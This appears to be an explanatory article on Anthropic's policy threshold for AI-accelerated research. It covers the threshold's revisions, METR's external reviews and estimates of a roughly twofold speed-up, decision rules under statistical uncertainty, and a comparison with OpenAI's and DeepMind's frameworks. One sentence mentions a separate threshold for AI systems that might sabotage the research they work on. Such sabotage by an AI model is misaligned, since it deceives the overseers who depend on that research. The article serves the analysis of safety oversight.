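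The threshold compares progress with its historical pace, so it excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI slowed by half, and AI restored the old pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It reasons that the slowdown might continue to offset AI's help, keeping progress steady. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic admits has been difficult to define in practice. A separate threshold in the policy covers the danger that AI systems with a large role in research might sabotage that research.

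### What crossing the threshold requires

A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy, but development does not automatically stop. If Anthropic publishes a risk report on such a model with significant redactions, at least one external reviewer must receive a version that omits only what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's public comments within 30 days. METR's review of the August report appeared nearly twelve weeks after the report, and if progress had doubled in speed, that would be enough time for what used to take about five and a half months.

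At this level of capability, Anthropic also plans to pursue ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and to test its models' behaviour systematically. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. It recommends further protections for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but does not promise to meet those recommendations alone.

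Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

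Neither situation clearly applied in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the public index, which made a clear lead hard to establish. The other commitment doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor lacks a strong safety argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not committed to do so.

Anthropic also decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, approve each risk report. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

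### How the threshold has changed

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for automated AI research at first. The changelog in version 3.4 records how it developed.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split it into automating entry-level research work and dramatically accelerating effective scaling |
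| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Revised how to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Excluded steady or slowing progress, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be |

The consequences of crossing the threshold also changed. In version 2.0, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company later dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

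The July revision took effect a week before 15 July, and METR later assessed Anthropic's models as of that date. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company redefines a threshold while approaching it, but this change probably didn't decide the outcome. It excludes only cases in which overall progress isn't speeding up, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was.

### From "very low" to "may imminently meet"

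In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its case depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a group that small, one answer was 6% of the sample.

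METR wrote in its May review that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, which was the main question by August.

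Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes this factor as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. That is the stricter of the two baselines when other factors are also speeding up progress.

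The private version expressed doubt that the public wording left out. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." These statements are compatible. For example, if Anthropic saw a 60% chance that the true figure was below its estimate, there would still be nearly a 40% chance that it was above two.

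Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its wider investigation at the company. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both conclusions can be true, because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

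Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". At 1.97 times the old pace, a year brings 23.6 months' worth of progress, about 11 days less than at double the pace. None of the measures of AI progress is precise enough to detect such a small difference. Outsiders can't check the calculation without the private figures. The policy's threshold refers to aggregate capability, so a reading of 2.03 on one leading indicator would not have shown that Anthropic had crossed it.

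Anthropic made its most direct public statement in an amendment to its share prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2 November amendment added to the 26 October filing that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition. A company selling shares has a legal incentive to mention even uncertain risks, so the new wording may partly reflect a lower standard for disclosure. A week after the amendment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model still fell short of the threshold.

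### Why an estimate near two can't settle it

METR's ratio of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat 1.9 as the middle of the plausible values, the true ratio has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2, so the data are compatible with a ratio above or below 2.

The real uncertainty is larger, because METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, the analyses made different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. A company could therefore report a ratio above or below 2 without falsifying anything, depending on which reasonable analysis it chose.

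Waiting for more data would take too long. On a logarithmic scale, METR's interval corresponds to a standard error of about

(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.16

Telling a ratio of 1.9 from one of 2 requires a standard error of about 0.026, a sixth of the error from a one-year record. If models keep coming out at the same rate, the error in a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 1.5. A sixfold reduction would therefore take more than three years of data. Even this ignores the error in the earlier slope, which new models can't reduce.

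### Central estimate or upper bound?

A company could act when its central estimate reaches 2, or as soon as the upper end of its interval does. In METR's case, the first rule would mean waiting and the second would mean acting now. The table shows how often each rule would lead the company to act, assuming a standard error of 0.16 and no other source of error.

| True ratio | Acting on the central estimate | Acting on the upper bound |
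|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | almost never | 1% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 92% | almost always |

If the threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress, an organisation that acts when its central estimate reaches the threshold will miss half of the cases in which progress has exactly doubled. Acting when the upper bound reaches it misses very few of these cases, but gives a false alarm more than half the time when progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

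Anthropic's record shows how hard it can be to recognise a false alarm. A cautious rule based on its highest slope ratio in April would have required the company to act. By September the jump looked like a one-time event, so acting would have seemed a mistake. In November, METR's estimate of roughly double made an early response look sensible again.

The better rule depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of acting unnecessarily and L the cost of failing to act when the threshold has been crossed. Acting has the lower expected cost if the probability of a crossing is greater than

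C / (C + L)

At a probability of 40%, this means acting if a missed crossing would do more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. An external review easily meets this standard, because METR's entire investigation took a little over half a person-year, a tiny burden compared with the harm of overlooking research that has begun to accelerate itself. Delaying a frontier model could cost billions of dollars and let less careful developers take the lead, so a company could reasonably want stronger evidence before doing that.

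This favours several thresholds instead of one. Anthropic could require an unredacted external review and tighter security once the upper bound passes 2, and reserve delays for when the central estimate passes 2. The policy already says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements.

### Rates in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI also has a threshold based on a rate, but a much higher one. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, one sign of the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace holds for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates but gives no multiple.

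OpenAI's fixed baseline year avoids the argument over which earlier period was fastest. A fivefold threshold is also easier to judge at present, because an estimate like METR's for Anthropic, with an upper limit of 2.8, would clearly fall short of it. But the warning comes late. If OpenAI needed three months at five times the 2024 pace to confirm that it had crossed the threshold, its models would by then have made fifteen months' worth of progress.
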